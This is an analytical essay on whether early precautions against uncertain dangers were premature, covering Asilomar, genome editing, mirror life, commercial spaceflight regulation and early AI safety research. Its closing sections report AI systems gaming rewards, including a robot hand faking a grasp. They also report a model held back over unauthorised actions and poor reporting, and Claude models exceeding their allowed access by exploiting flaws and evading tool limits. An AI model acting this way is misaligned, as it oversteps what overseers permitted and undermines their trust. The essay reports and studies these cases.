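In the most direct test, NIH scientists used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. They put its DNA into weakened *E. coli* in a high-containment laboratory, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. Live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. Some other forms of the recombinant DNA did cause infections when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself. Critics fairly argued that a few experiments with one virus could not settle the general question.

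Other evidence made the original fears less plausible:

- At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, infectious disease experts concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, called K-12, could not become a cause of epidemics just by gaining a piece of foreign DNA.
- Bacteria with added genes generally lost out to ordinary bacteria when the two competed.
- Biologists found that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria usually cannot make the right protein from them.
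- They also found growing evidence that unrelated organisms exchange DNA in nature.

NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of precaution, and it later exempted most of them. Lederberg's fear of rigid rules did not come true at the national level, largely because the guidelines were conditions of NIH funding, which officials could change without a new law.

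### Grace's verdict

In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) checked the case against six features that can make early work on a risk look unpromising, and assessed how successful the conference had been. MIRI, the AI safety institute that published the study, cautioned that nobody had independently vetted its conclusions.

Grace found that the feared dangers were almost nonexistent. The precautions do not explain the lack of harm, because scientists continued the work for decades after NIH dropped most of its restrictions. In 2004, Berg wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments in 30 years, with no documented hazard to public health.

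There are exceptions in genetic engineering more broadly. Church told Grace about a modified mousepox virus that unexpectedly became more dangerous to mice. Deliberate misuse is also a much greater danger than the accidents that worried people in 1975.

It is harder to say whether the scientists should have known better. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued in 1974 that such recombinants already arose in nature, and that new ones would not spread because they had no advantage over existing bacteria. Two British scientists also presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass genes to other gut bacteria. But few of the people assessing the hazards had experience with epidemics, and nobody yet knew about the interruptions in animal genes.

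Berg told Grace that most of his committee had expected little or no risk, but that nobody could put it at zero. A small chance of disaster can justify a precaution if

p × r × H > C,

where p is the chance that the danger is real, H is the harm it would do, r is the share of that harm the precaution would prevent and C is the cost of the precaution. Suppose the chance is one in 1,000 and the harm would be 10,000 times the cost. A precaution that prevents half of the harm is then worth five times what it costs, but one that prevents a twentieth is worth only half.

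The scientists knew little about r either. Grace imagines that germs escape from a laboratory about once a month, and that better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. These precautions halve the harm if the germ causes stomach aches, but only delay disaster by about a month if a single outbreak would destroy civilisation. Grace thinks the Asilomar precautions would have helped somewhat against a real danger, but doubts that anyone can say how much.

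The moratorium lasted about seven months, but some experiments waited much longer. Watson remembered a delay of "a couple of year[s]", during which he thought about regulations instead of science. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a British biological defence laboratory, because the rules required very high containment. Yi notes that UCSF researchers broke the rules while racing to clone insulin. But the delay to medicine was probably short, because the biotechnology company Genentech produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978 and trials in people began in 1980.

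The most useful lasting effect of the new rules was better laboratory safety. Many biochemists had entered the field without training in handling germs, and experienced microbiologists were horrified to see students pour gallons of live culture down the drain. The rules forced people to learn safer habits, which also protected them from ordinary germs.

Grace also credits the conference with winning public trust and helping to avoid legislation. It may not deserve much credit for avoiding legislation, since the scientists' own warning had prompted the bills in Congress. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, still thinks "things would have been a lot worse" if the scientists had kept quiet.

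Critics were right that limits on ordinary recombinant DNA research would do more harm than the research itself. The stricter NIH guidelines turned out to be unnecessary, although a short pause followed by adjustable rules was a reasonable response to what people knew in 1975. Keeping strict rules until the end of 1978 was less reasonable, because experts had dismissed the main fear about the K-12 strain of E. coli in 1977.

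### What the conference left out

Baltimore announced at the start that the conference would not discuss biological weapons or the use of genetic engineering on people. Berg and Singer, who had warned about one risk of the technology, later defended leaving out its future uses, writing that it had been "premature to consider applications that were so speculative and certainly not imminent".

The claim that weapons could wait was wrong about the danger. One of the working groups at the Asilomar conference thought military uses might be the greatest hazard and called for a treaty to ban them. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly ran a large weapons programme, which used recombinant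 DNA to make germs more dangerous. Whether leaving weapons out did any harm is unresolved, because a meeting of biologists probably could not have stopped a secret state programme.

Critics also objected that the people who wanted to do the research were deciding how to limit it. Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, sent the conference an open letter demanding public participation. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who spoke there, told the scientists that weighing risks against benefits was "a social decision". Some participants also had money at stake. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium.

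In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that such conferences let a technology's developers decide which questions the public gets to discuss. Berg and Baltimore reply that Asilomar succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They are probably right that a wider agenda would have prevented agreement in three and a half days, but that is a reason to discuss the other questions elsewhere. The organisers instead postponed them until they became more pressing.

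### Heritable genome editing

Changing human heredity became feasible about forty years later. CRISPR, a tool that scientists adapted for gene editing in 2012, made it much easier to alter DNA at a chosen point. If someone edits an embryo that becomes a child, the child can pass the changes on to later generations.

In January 2015 Berg, Baltimore and other scientists met lawyers and ethicists in Napa, California. They urged researchers not to create edited babies while society discussed the risks and ethics, but supported further research. Another group, led by the biotechnology executive Edward Lanphier, wanted scientists to stop editing human embryos even in the laboratory. That December an international summit in Washington concluded that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible until scientists had dealt with the safety problems and the public broadly agreed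 to it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker told bioethicists to "get out of the way", arguing that people die when an effective treatment is delayed even briefly. Church thought the usual safety tests for new treatments were a better model than a ban, which might hold back good research and drive the practice underground.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection, and scientists around the world condemned the experiment. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019.

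That year Berg joined scientists and ethicists from seven countries in calling for a temporary global moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. An international summit in 2023 still found heritable editing unacceptable, and in 2025 three professional and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium. More than 70 countries have outlawed heritable editing, according to *The Biorisk Question*, an essay by the biotechnology company Asimov.

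The danger that someone would use the technique too early was real, though there is little public information about how it has affected the children's health. Restraint was also reasonable because no treatment was ready in 2015, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease could have their embryos screened instead. Pinker's argument about delay is much stronger when doctors have a treatment that works.

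The claim that limits were premature was wrong about pregnancies from edited embryos, but right about Lanphier's proposal to stop laboratory research. In 2016, British scientists began editing embryos under licence without starting pregnancies. Their work helped to show that editing can cause serious unintended damage. A complete halt would have prevented them from finding some of the best evidence for caution.

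The 2015 statements also failed to stop He Jiankui. In 1974 the field was small and a few funders had great influence over it. By 2018 a scientist could edit embryos with widely available tools and private money, so a voluntary agreement among leading researchers gave much less protection.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and predators recognise molecules partly by shape, so they might fail to attack it.

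In December 2024 dozens of scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They concluded that mirror bacteria could cause "unprecedented and irreversible harm" to people and ecosystems, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. Some of them had worked towards creating mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The scientists do not think anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

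The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, a January 2025 briefing for US legislators, notes that nobody can yet make a mirror-image organism and that some scientists think doing so is more than ten years away. Some researchers doubt that it is wise to raise alarms and call for moratoriums so far ahead. The chemist Ting Zhu, who works on mirror-image molecules, defended research on them in *Nature* in September 2025. The molecules cannot reproduce, and they could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

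The forecast of ten years or more is not very reassuring. Baltimore told Grace that he knew of nobody who had predicted the methods that suddenly made recombinant DNA easy. Negotiating a treaty could also take much of that time.

Policy advisers disagree about the order of the steps:

- The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments could come first and prepare the way for stronger government action.
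- Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, advise the United States to start on slow measures, such as laws and treaties, in parallel with quicker ones.
- Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, want a more nuanced debate than one about a ban, with points along the way at which society decides whether research should continue.

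Most decisions so far have been voluntary. Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. ECOticias, an environmental news site, reports that a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium on mirror cells. The National Academies held a workshop on the science and its possible governance and published the proceedings in 2026.

For mirror bacteria, governments cannot simply copy the way NIH loosened its recombinant DNA guidelines. Scientists could test recombinant bacteria under containment because a single escape was unlikely to cause a disaster. The first mirror bacterium might already be too dangerous to test this way. Researchers can still study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which cannot multiply, and officials could relax or tighten limits based on the results.

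Scientists do not yet know whether mirror bacteria would be as dangerous as the warning suggests, because the evidence comes from theory and from experiments on the bacteria's components. A moratorium on creating them is still reasonable, because it would disrupt little work while nobody is trying to make one, and the possible harm is permanent. The claim that limits are premature is stronger for earlier research, where they could delay useful drugs, but it is also unresolved. Scientists do not yet agree on which step would make the remaining steps easy.

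## Waiting for commercial spaceflight to mature before regulating passenger safety

Joshua Lederberg worried at Asilomar about fixing rules in law too early. The US Congress had a similar worry about private spaceflight and wrote into law the claim that safety rules were premature. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses private rocket launches, but since 2004 Congress has barred it, with some exceptions, from making rules for the safety of the people on board.

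The ban is known as the "learning period". Congress wanted companies to find out which designs and practices worked before officials wrote any of them into regulations. The ban was supposed to last eight years, but it now runs until 1 January 2028, for a total of 23 years.

### How the learning period works

The FAA still regulates launches to protect people outside the spacecraft. A company needs a licence to launch and must complete a test flight before it carries passengers. Crews need training, life support and fire suppression, because a pilot who passes out could endanger people on the ground. These rules also help passengers, but the FAA does not certify a spacecraft as safe for them.

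Passengers give informed consent instead. According to the FAA's *Human Space Flight*, the operator must tell them in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle. It must also describe the known hazards, warn that there may be unknown ones, give the safety record of every type of vehicle that has carried people, and let passengers ask questions before they sign a consent form.

The main exception lets the FAA restrict a design feature or operating practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or that contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so. Only commercial flights with people aboard count, so the FAA cannot base such a restriction on the loss of the government's space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, or on the September 2022 failure of a Blue Origin rocket with nobody aboard.

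Congress has moved the end date at least seven times. The dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) and the amendment notes in *51 U.S.C. Chapter 509*.

| Year of decision | New end date | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 October 2015 | about 3 years |
| 2015 | 1 October 2023 | 8 years |
| 2023 | 1 January 2024 | 3 months |
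| 2023 | 9 March 2024 | 10 weeks |
| 2024 | 11 May 2024 | 9 weeks |
| 2024 | 1 January 2025 | nearly 8 months |
| 2024 | 1 January 2028 | 3 years |

### The case for waiting

In 2004 people expected passenger flights to begin almost immediately, but the first did not come until 2021. The early extensions were easy to defend because there were too few flights to base rules on, as SpaceNews has reported. *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent*, a paper by the advocacy group Alliance for Space Development, argues that Congress meant to allow eight years of paying flights. On that reading, the learning period should last until at least 2029.

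The vehicles also differ so much that a detailed rule suited to one could make no sense for another. Virgin Galactic's spaceplane glides to a runway, Blue Origin's capsule goes straight up and comes down under parachutes, and SpaceX's Dragon goes into orbit and lands in the sea. The Commercial Spaceflight Federation, a trade body, told Aerospace America in 2024 that rules written now would reflect existing vehicles and could favour the companies already flying them. A SpaceX executive warned Congress of "freezing the industry at an early stage".

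Waiting to regulate passenger safety is easier to justify for commercial spaceflight than it was for leaded petrol, because spaceflight passengers choose the risk, unlike the children who breathed lead from car exhausts.

The alliance also compares spaceflight with early aviation, which it says had over two decades of little or no regulation. That is about right counting from the Wright brothers' flight in 1903 to the first federal air safety law in 1926. But the first scheduled airline began in 1914, only 12 years before that law, so the period with paying passengers was much shorter. For spaceflight, 23 years from the first private flight in 2004 would end in 2027, and 12 years from the first passengers in 2021 would end in 2033, so the comparison can support either ending the learning period now or extending it again.

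In 2023 the FAA set up a committee to advise on the scope of future passenger rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), the committee reported in April 2025 that it saw no "urgent need for a new safety framework", because the industry "remains in an early development phase". The FAA had planned to draw the members from companies that held or wanted licences, training firms, industry groups and universities. The members knew the vehicles well, but many would have had to follow the rules they were advising on.

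### The case for ending it

Congress had asked for an independent review, and the FAA hired the RAND Corporation to do it. *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (Ligor, Miller and colleagues, 2023) recommended letting the learning period expire that October and giving the FAA more resources, but it did not recommend particular rules or a date for them. The FAA reached a similar conclusion the same year in its *U.S. Department of Transportation Evaluation of Commercial Human Space Flight Activities* and declared both itself and the industry ready to start developing a new safety framework.

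Neither was asking for immediate regulation. The FAA expected a final rule to take about five years from the start of the advisory committee in April 2023, which would have meant rules around 2028. But the law prevents the FAA from even proposing rules until the wait ends, so the drafting time is added to the wait. If the FAA starts in January 2028 and the committee's work has saved it two years, the rules will be final around 2031.

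The companies disagreed, and all the human spaceflight operators on the FAA's standing advisory committee called the learning period "crucial". The committee said the industry would not be ready until flights were routine and frequent, "which could take decades". It also doubted that the FAA had enough staff to write the rules. The FAA did lack staff, but it had little reason to hire experts for work it was forbidden to do, and Congress could fund the hiring.

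Supporters of waiting want companies to agree on voluntary standards first, so that the FAA can build on them. ASTM, an organisation that publishes technical standards, set up a committee for this in 2016. In 2023 the FAA found that progress was "not as advanced as expected", and in 2024 congressional auditors also called it slow. The 2025 committee replied that the pace matched the industry's minimal growth.

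The FAA gave several reasons why standards were slow to appear. Companies want their engineers to build vehicles rather than write standards, and they fear that sharing safety problems would help rivals or scare off investors. The law protects safety data that airlines volunteer but has no such protection for space companies. The FAA also thought the delay was partly due to the lack of regulations to set the standards' boundaries and direction. If so, waiting for standards before writing regulations also delays the standards.

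Some precautions depend little on the vehicle's design. Janet Kavandi, a former astronaut and former president of the spaceplane company Sierra Space, opposes ending the learning period but told Aerospace America that rules on seat restraints were "a no-brainer". Several people whom Ligor and colleagues interviewed would have started with data reporting and with performance standards for things like fire suppression and emergency exits. A performance standard sets a result, such as getting everyone out within a certain time, and lets the company decide how to achieve it. The immaturity of vehicle designs is a good argument against detailed engineering rules but a weak one against these measures.

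### Indicators without thresholds

In 2015 Congress asked the FAA for metrics that might show when the industry and the government were ready for rules. Two years later the FAA produced 22 indicators in three groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Readiness of the industry | whether people fly for adventure, for work or as transport; how many companies offer flights; evidence of unsafe operations |
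| Progress on safety | how far companies share safety data, agree on standards and check that they follow them |
| Readiness of the government | the FAA's experience; the status of the learning period |

Nineteen of the 22 indicators begin with "the extent to which", and none sets a number that would count as ready. The FAA admitted in 2023 that the indicators "did not have specific and measurable metrics". Several people told Ligor and colleagues that the indicators were vague, perhaps on purpose, and most of those involved had shown little interest in committing to targets in advance. The FAA had presented the lack of a threshold as an advantage because it gave Congress "maximum flexibility".

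One indicator is circular because Congress is supposed to consult the list of indicators when it decides whether to end the learning period, and the list includes the status of the learning period. Others could support either ending or extending it. Evidence of unsafe operations, for example, might mean that passengers need rules, or that the technology is too immature for anyone to write good ones.

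In 2019 the FAA found that no part of the industry was ready. In 2023 it used the same list of indicators and found the industry ready, while admitting that companies still had no shared system for reporting safety problems and no robust set of standards. Flights had increased a lot, but nobody had decided how many flights would make up for missing standards. The advisory committee reasonably asked how the FAA had used the indicators to reach its 2023 conclusion.

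The learning period has an end date, but that date does not depend on the industry reaching any particular condition. Congress must decide again each time, and almost any state of the industry can justify an extension. If there are few flights, Congress can argue that there is too little experience to write rules, and if flights increase, it can argue that rules might hold back new vehicles that are about to appear.

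Politics also favours renewing the ban. The companies that would pay for the rules are few and united, while most of the people the rules might protect don't yet know that they will fly. Congress can extend the ban with one line in a larger bill, and it put the latest extension in a defence bill. Wayne Monteith, who ran the FAA's space office from 2019 to 2022, asked in Aerospace America, "At what point have we learned enough?"

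Kavandi did propose a threshold of several hundred flights of a single design. Anyone can check whether a design has met it, but it is very high. By December 2025 Dragon had completed 18 flights with people aboard, or a little over three a year since 2020. At that rate it would reach 300 in about 2113. The Space Shuttle retired after 135 flights, so it would never have qualified.

It would be better to use different triggers for different rules. For example, Congress could let the FAA draft basic requirements for exits and restraints once companies had carried 100 paying passengers, and reserve detailed design rules for vehicles that had flown 100 times. Those numbers are arbitrary, but everyone would know in advance what would end the wait. The 2025 committee recommended a new list of indicators. Some people would rather compare the costs and benefits of each proposed rule, which also avoids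 having to decide whether a whole industry is mature.

### What the safety record can prove

No passenger or government astronaut had died on an American commercial spaceflight by November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The only fatal accident was in October 2014, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke apart on a test flight, killing the co-pilot and seriously injuring the pilot.

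The figures in the FAA's *U.S. Human Space Flight Safety Record* (2025) add up to 60 commercial flights with people aboard by 20 December 2025. One of those flights ended in a fatal accident, a rate of 1.7 per cent, but with so few flights the true rate could easily be between about 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 13. That range also assumes that every flight carried the same risk, although the vehicles were very different.

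A passenger cares mostly about one vehicle. If the chance of a fatal accident on each flight is p, the chance of n flights without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The table applies this to Dragon's 18 safe flights. The last column gives how many consecutive flights without a fatal accident would rule out each level of risk with 95 per cent confidence.

| Risk per flight | Chance of 18 safe flights | Safe flights needed to rule it out |
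|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 | 15% | 29 |
| 1 in 68, the Shuttle's record | 76% | about 200 |
| 1 in 270, NASA's limit for commercial crew vehicles | 94% | about 810 |
| 1 in 670,000, roughly the US airline accident rate in 2023 | nearly 100% | about 2 million |

A vehicle as dangerous as the Shuttle would have a 76 per cent chance of matching Dragon's record. The Shuttle flew 24 times before the Challenger disaster. NASA's limit of 1 in 270 comes from engineering calculations, because no vehicle has flown often enough to measure a risk that small.

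The record therefore can't show whether commercial spaceflight is safe or whether passengers need new rules. At a few flights a year, accident statistics will remain inconclusive for decades, just as 15 years without another big satellite collision was too little evidence to judge the risk from orbital debris. Near misses, test results and engineering analysis would be more informative, but companies treat much of this as confidential, and Ligor and colleagues could not directly assess any company's safety practices. This also weakens informed consent, because the safety record is too short to tell passengers much and they have little independent information to add to it.

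### Rules made after an accident

The FAA has never used its power to make passenger rules after an accident, and only the 2014 crash has met the conditions for using it. Investigators of that crash made eight recommendations to the FAA but did not call for new regulations. The recommendations led to revised inspection procedures and helped bring about the ASTM committee. The Alliance for Space Development argues that the FAA needs no further authority when it hasn't used the authority it has.

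An accident gives officials solid evidence about one cause, but the exception lets them address only that cause and others that have already led to an injury or a near miss, so someone has to face the danger first. Monteith expects the death of a celebrity passenger to bring demands for quick and badly reasoned fixes. Celebrities have already flown, including the actor William Shatner, who flew with Blue Origin in 2021. In 1996, after a high-profile airline accident, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation but kept its duty to regulate it. The FAA must still both promote and regulate commercial spaceflight.

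Companies made about eight flights a year with people aboard between January 2021 and June 2024. At that rate they would make 40 during a five-year rulemaking. The chance of at least one fatal accident in 40 flights is about 45 per cent if the vehicles are as risky as the Shuttle, and 14 per cent if they just meet NASA's risk limit. An accident could easily happen before the FAA finishes its rules, even if it starts early. Congress could reduce the danger of hasty rules by letting the FAA draft and consult on them now but not put them into effect yet.

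### Scoring the learning period

The claim that passenger rules were premature was right when Congress extended the learning period in 2012 and 2015. American companies carried no paying passengers until 2021, and officials would have been writing rules for vehicles that had barely flown. The 2014 death does not change this. The rules Congress postponed could apply only to flights carrying people for payment, so they probably would not have covered that test.

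The claim is still unresolved for the extensions since 2023. No passenger has been hurt, but there have been too few flights to show that the danger is small. The claim will prove wrong if a passenger dies of something that a basic rule on restraints, fire or exits would have prevented. Several hundred more flights without such a death would be good evidence that it was right. Either way, extending the period without setting a threshold for ending it was a mistake, since a threshold would not have burdened companies until they reached it.

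## Doubting that early work on AI risk can be useful

In the 2010s some AI researchers argued that even research on the danger of hostile AI was a poor use of time, because nobody knew enough about such a machine to do anything useful. They went further than Congress, which postponed rules for space passengers but never discouraged engineers from studying how to protect them.

### Ng's comparison with Mars

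Andrew Ng gave the best-known version of this argument in 2015. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and was then at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng compared preventing AI from "turning evil" to fighting overpopulation on Mars. Ng said either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

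Ng's main evidence was how badly computers learned. Translation programs had been trained on nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated worse than bilingual people. Ng concluded that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms".

According to Fortune (2016), Ng had no objection to committees on AI risk but didn't want to sit on one. A year later he complained that hype about evil AI was covering up a more serious problem, the loss of jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

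The argument is stronger than the joke about Mars suggests. Researchers who don't know how a future machine will work have to guess, and most of their guesses will be wrong. Suppose a year of research has a 2 per cent chance of applying to the machine people eventually build if it is done today, and a 40 per cent chance if it is done a decade later. A funder who waits can expect 20 times as much applicable research for the same money, and can spend on job losses in the meantime.

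The philosopher Toby Ord discussed this trade-off in a 2014 essay. He agreed that the difficulty of seeing far ahead favours late work, but thought that some work is worth more when done early, such as choosing a field's direction and training the people who will train others. Some research must also be done in sequence, so hiring ten times as many people at the end won't make it go ten times as fast.

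The Mars comparison also leaves out that several companies were trying to build human-level AI, while nobody was trying to overcrowd Mars. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought a better comparison was a project to move the human race to Mars with no plan for what to breathe there. His version represents the companies' intentions more fairly, but it doesn't show that anyone in 2015 knew how to design the safeguards human-level AI would need.

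### Six marks of unpromising work

Past cases might show whether early work on a poorly understood danger can succeed. In 2015, MIRI published two case studies on this question by Katja Grace. MIRI itself worked on AI risk, so it had an interest in finding that early work can succeed.

Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had told Grace why AI safety work looked unpromising to him. Grace took six features of that work from their conversation and checked whether the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA had them too.

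| Feature | Asilomar | AI safety work in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty: the problem is unlike earlier ones | partly, since the organisms were new but gloves and quarantine were not | yes, more than Asilomar |
| Little concern among leading scientists | no | partly, since experts disagreed and AI researchers rarely led the work |
| Complexity: the prediction is harder to reason about than the basic physics of climate change | yes | yes |
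| Narrow solutions, with little value if the danger is absent | mostly, apart from better laboratory safety | for some of the work |
| Little feedback on whether the work is helping | yes | probably |
| Action 15 years or more before the danger | no | mostly yes |

Asilomar shows that scientists can organise a response to a new and complicated risk with little feedback. But it is a poor test of Ng's claim, because the scientists already had the technique they were worried about. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away. There also turned out to be almost no danger, so nobody can tell how well their precautions would have worked against a real one.

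Grace points out that people can get feedback on whether they are reducing the risk of a disaster that has never happened if they can measure something closely tied to that risk. For example, if carbon dioxide determines the chance that the ocean current warming Europe will stop, the level of carbon dioxide shows whether a policy is working, even if the current never slows. AI safety researchers had no strong measure of this kind in 2015.

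### Szilard and the chain reaction

Grace's other study, of the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, is closer to Ng's case because Szilard acted before anyone knew how the danger would work. In London in 1933, he wondered whether some element might release two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. If each of those released two more, 80 doublings would produce about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly one for every atom in half a kilogram of uranium.

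Szilard applied for a patent on the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only among themselves, in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard predicted that "it will appear to many people premature to take some action" until it was too late.

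It was reasonable to ignore Szilard's patent in 1934. The leading British physicists thought his scheme was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanism he had in mind. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog concludes that the device in the patent would not have worked, and that its reactions depended on clusters of neutrons nobody had detected. Szilard also knew of no element that behaved as required, since chemists in Berlin did not discover that uranium atoms split until December 1938.

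When news of the discovery of nuclear fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard saw almost at once that it might make a chain reaction possible, and he asked Enrico Fermi to keep further work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

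By early April, Szilard and a few friends had won support for secrecy from physicists in Britain and America and from the editor of the main American physics journal. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They doubted everyone would keep to a pact, and a mistaken press report had led them to think Americans had already published the main result. On 22 April they published an estimate that each split atom releases between three and four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

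Joliot's team also thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. Weart notes that this was entirely correct for the only design then under discussion, which needed tons of natural uranium. But nobody had seriously considered separating out the rare form of uranium that works far better, or discovered plutonium. An estimate of how long a technology will take can be sound for known designs and still turn out wrong when someone finds another design.

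Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi's university, at Szilard's urging, asked him to hold back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, is less sure that withholding the result mattered, because Soviet scientists published accurate figures for carbon and the Germans apparently didn't notice.

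According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat. This may have made little difference, since the project was far behind for other reasons. Szilard and Albert Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, but the committee that Roosevelt set up does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. The patent did not keep the idea secret or interest the military. As with the Asilomar study, nobody had independently checked these conclusions.

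Szilard's precautions in 1934 and 1935 achieved almost nothing, which gives Ng's view some support. But five years of thinking about chain reactions had prepared Szilard to recognise the danger within weeks of the discovery of fission. Neither study tests action 15 years ahead, since Szilard filed his patent only 11 years before the first atomic bomb.

### Which early AI research came into use

AI itself offers a more direct test. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way for a computer to learn a goal that people can recognise but can't easily write down. It has three steps, which repeat:

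1. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour, A and B, and picks the better one.
2. A second program learns to give each clip a score, r, that predicts the person's choices.
3. The system practises getting high scores.

The scoring program assumes that

chance of choosing A = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If A scores two points more than B, for instance, the person should choose A about 88 per cent of the time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

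Five years later, OpenAI used the method to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used the same method, which other companies soon adopted. So two years after Ng's interview, researchers worried about advanced AI had produced a method that nearly every large developer came to need.

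This is good evidence that early safety research can be useful, but weaker evidence that it reduced the danger. Companies wanted obedient chatbots for commercial reasons and might have invented the method anyway. The method also made chatbots much more popular, which probably brought more money into AI. Christiano argued in 2023 that the research had still been worthwhile. The method's main weakness, that it rewards whatever looks good to the person judging, was visible from the start. One simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only seemed to be holding the ball.

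Other early work identified problems without solving them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, used the example of a cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cover the mess up, and one trying to clean faster might knock over a vase. Developers now test for similar behaviour, though nobody has found a way to prevent it completely.

Much of the more abstract work was never used. MIRI's researchers studied how an ideal reasoner should make decisions and how it should assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. In 2015 they and a co-author from Oxford tried to write down goals for a machine that would neither resist being switched off nor try to get itself switched off, and reported that none of their proposals fully worked. The researchers mostly assumed a machine with an explicit mathematical goal, but companies built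 neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text. MIRI later moved most of its effort from technical research to public argument.

It was hard to tell in advance which work would be useful. Grace suggested in 2015 that basic research on decision theory would be valuable even if AI turned out to be safe, but that specific methods for containing an AI would not. Developers have made little use of the decision theory, while containment is now routine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, recommends keeping models in sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) during research. But sandboxes came from ordinary computer security, so early AI safety researchers can't take much credit for them.

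The claim that nobody could do useful work yet was partly right. Research that depended on guessing how future AI would be designed mostly went unused, as Ng's argument would predict. Christiano's team did better by working on a fault in the AI systems of the time that was likely to matter more as the systems improved.

Ord gives a reason why it is risky for safety researchers to wait until the design is clear. Soviet spies obtained important ideas from the American and British bomb programmes within roughly two months to two years of each breakthrough, despite wartime security. If AI secrets leak as quickly, a company that builds a powerful system first and plans to make it safe afterwards will have little time to do so before rivals catch up. This is a good argument for doing safety research alongside other AI research, but it does not show that anyone should start decades ahead.

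### How far away the danger was

Ng's estimate of hundreds or thousands of years was unusual even at the time. In a 2016 survey led by Grace, 352 AI researchers on average gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Ng was right that AI needed new ideas, but one of the most important, the transformer, came out in 2017, two years after his estimate. Its inventors first tested it on translation, and nearly all of today's large language models are built on it.

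In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had expected to put into ChatGPT the following month. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). According to Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*), it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within the limits of its authority and whether it reported what it had done.

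The following month, Anthropic described things its Claude models had done during tests and internal use that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
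- using link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

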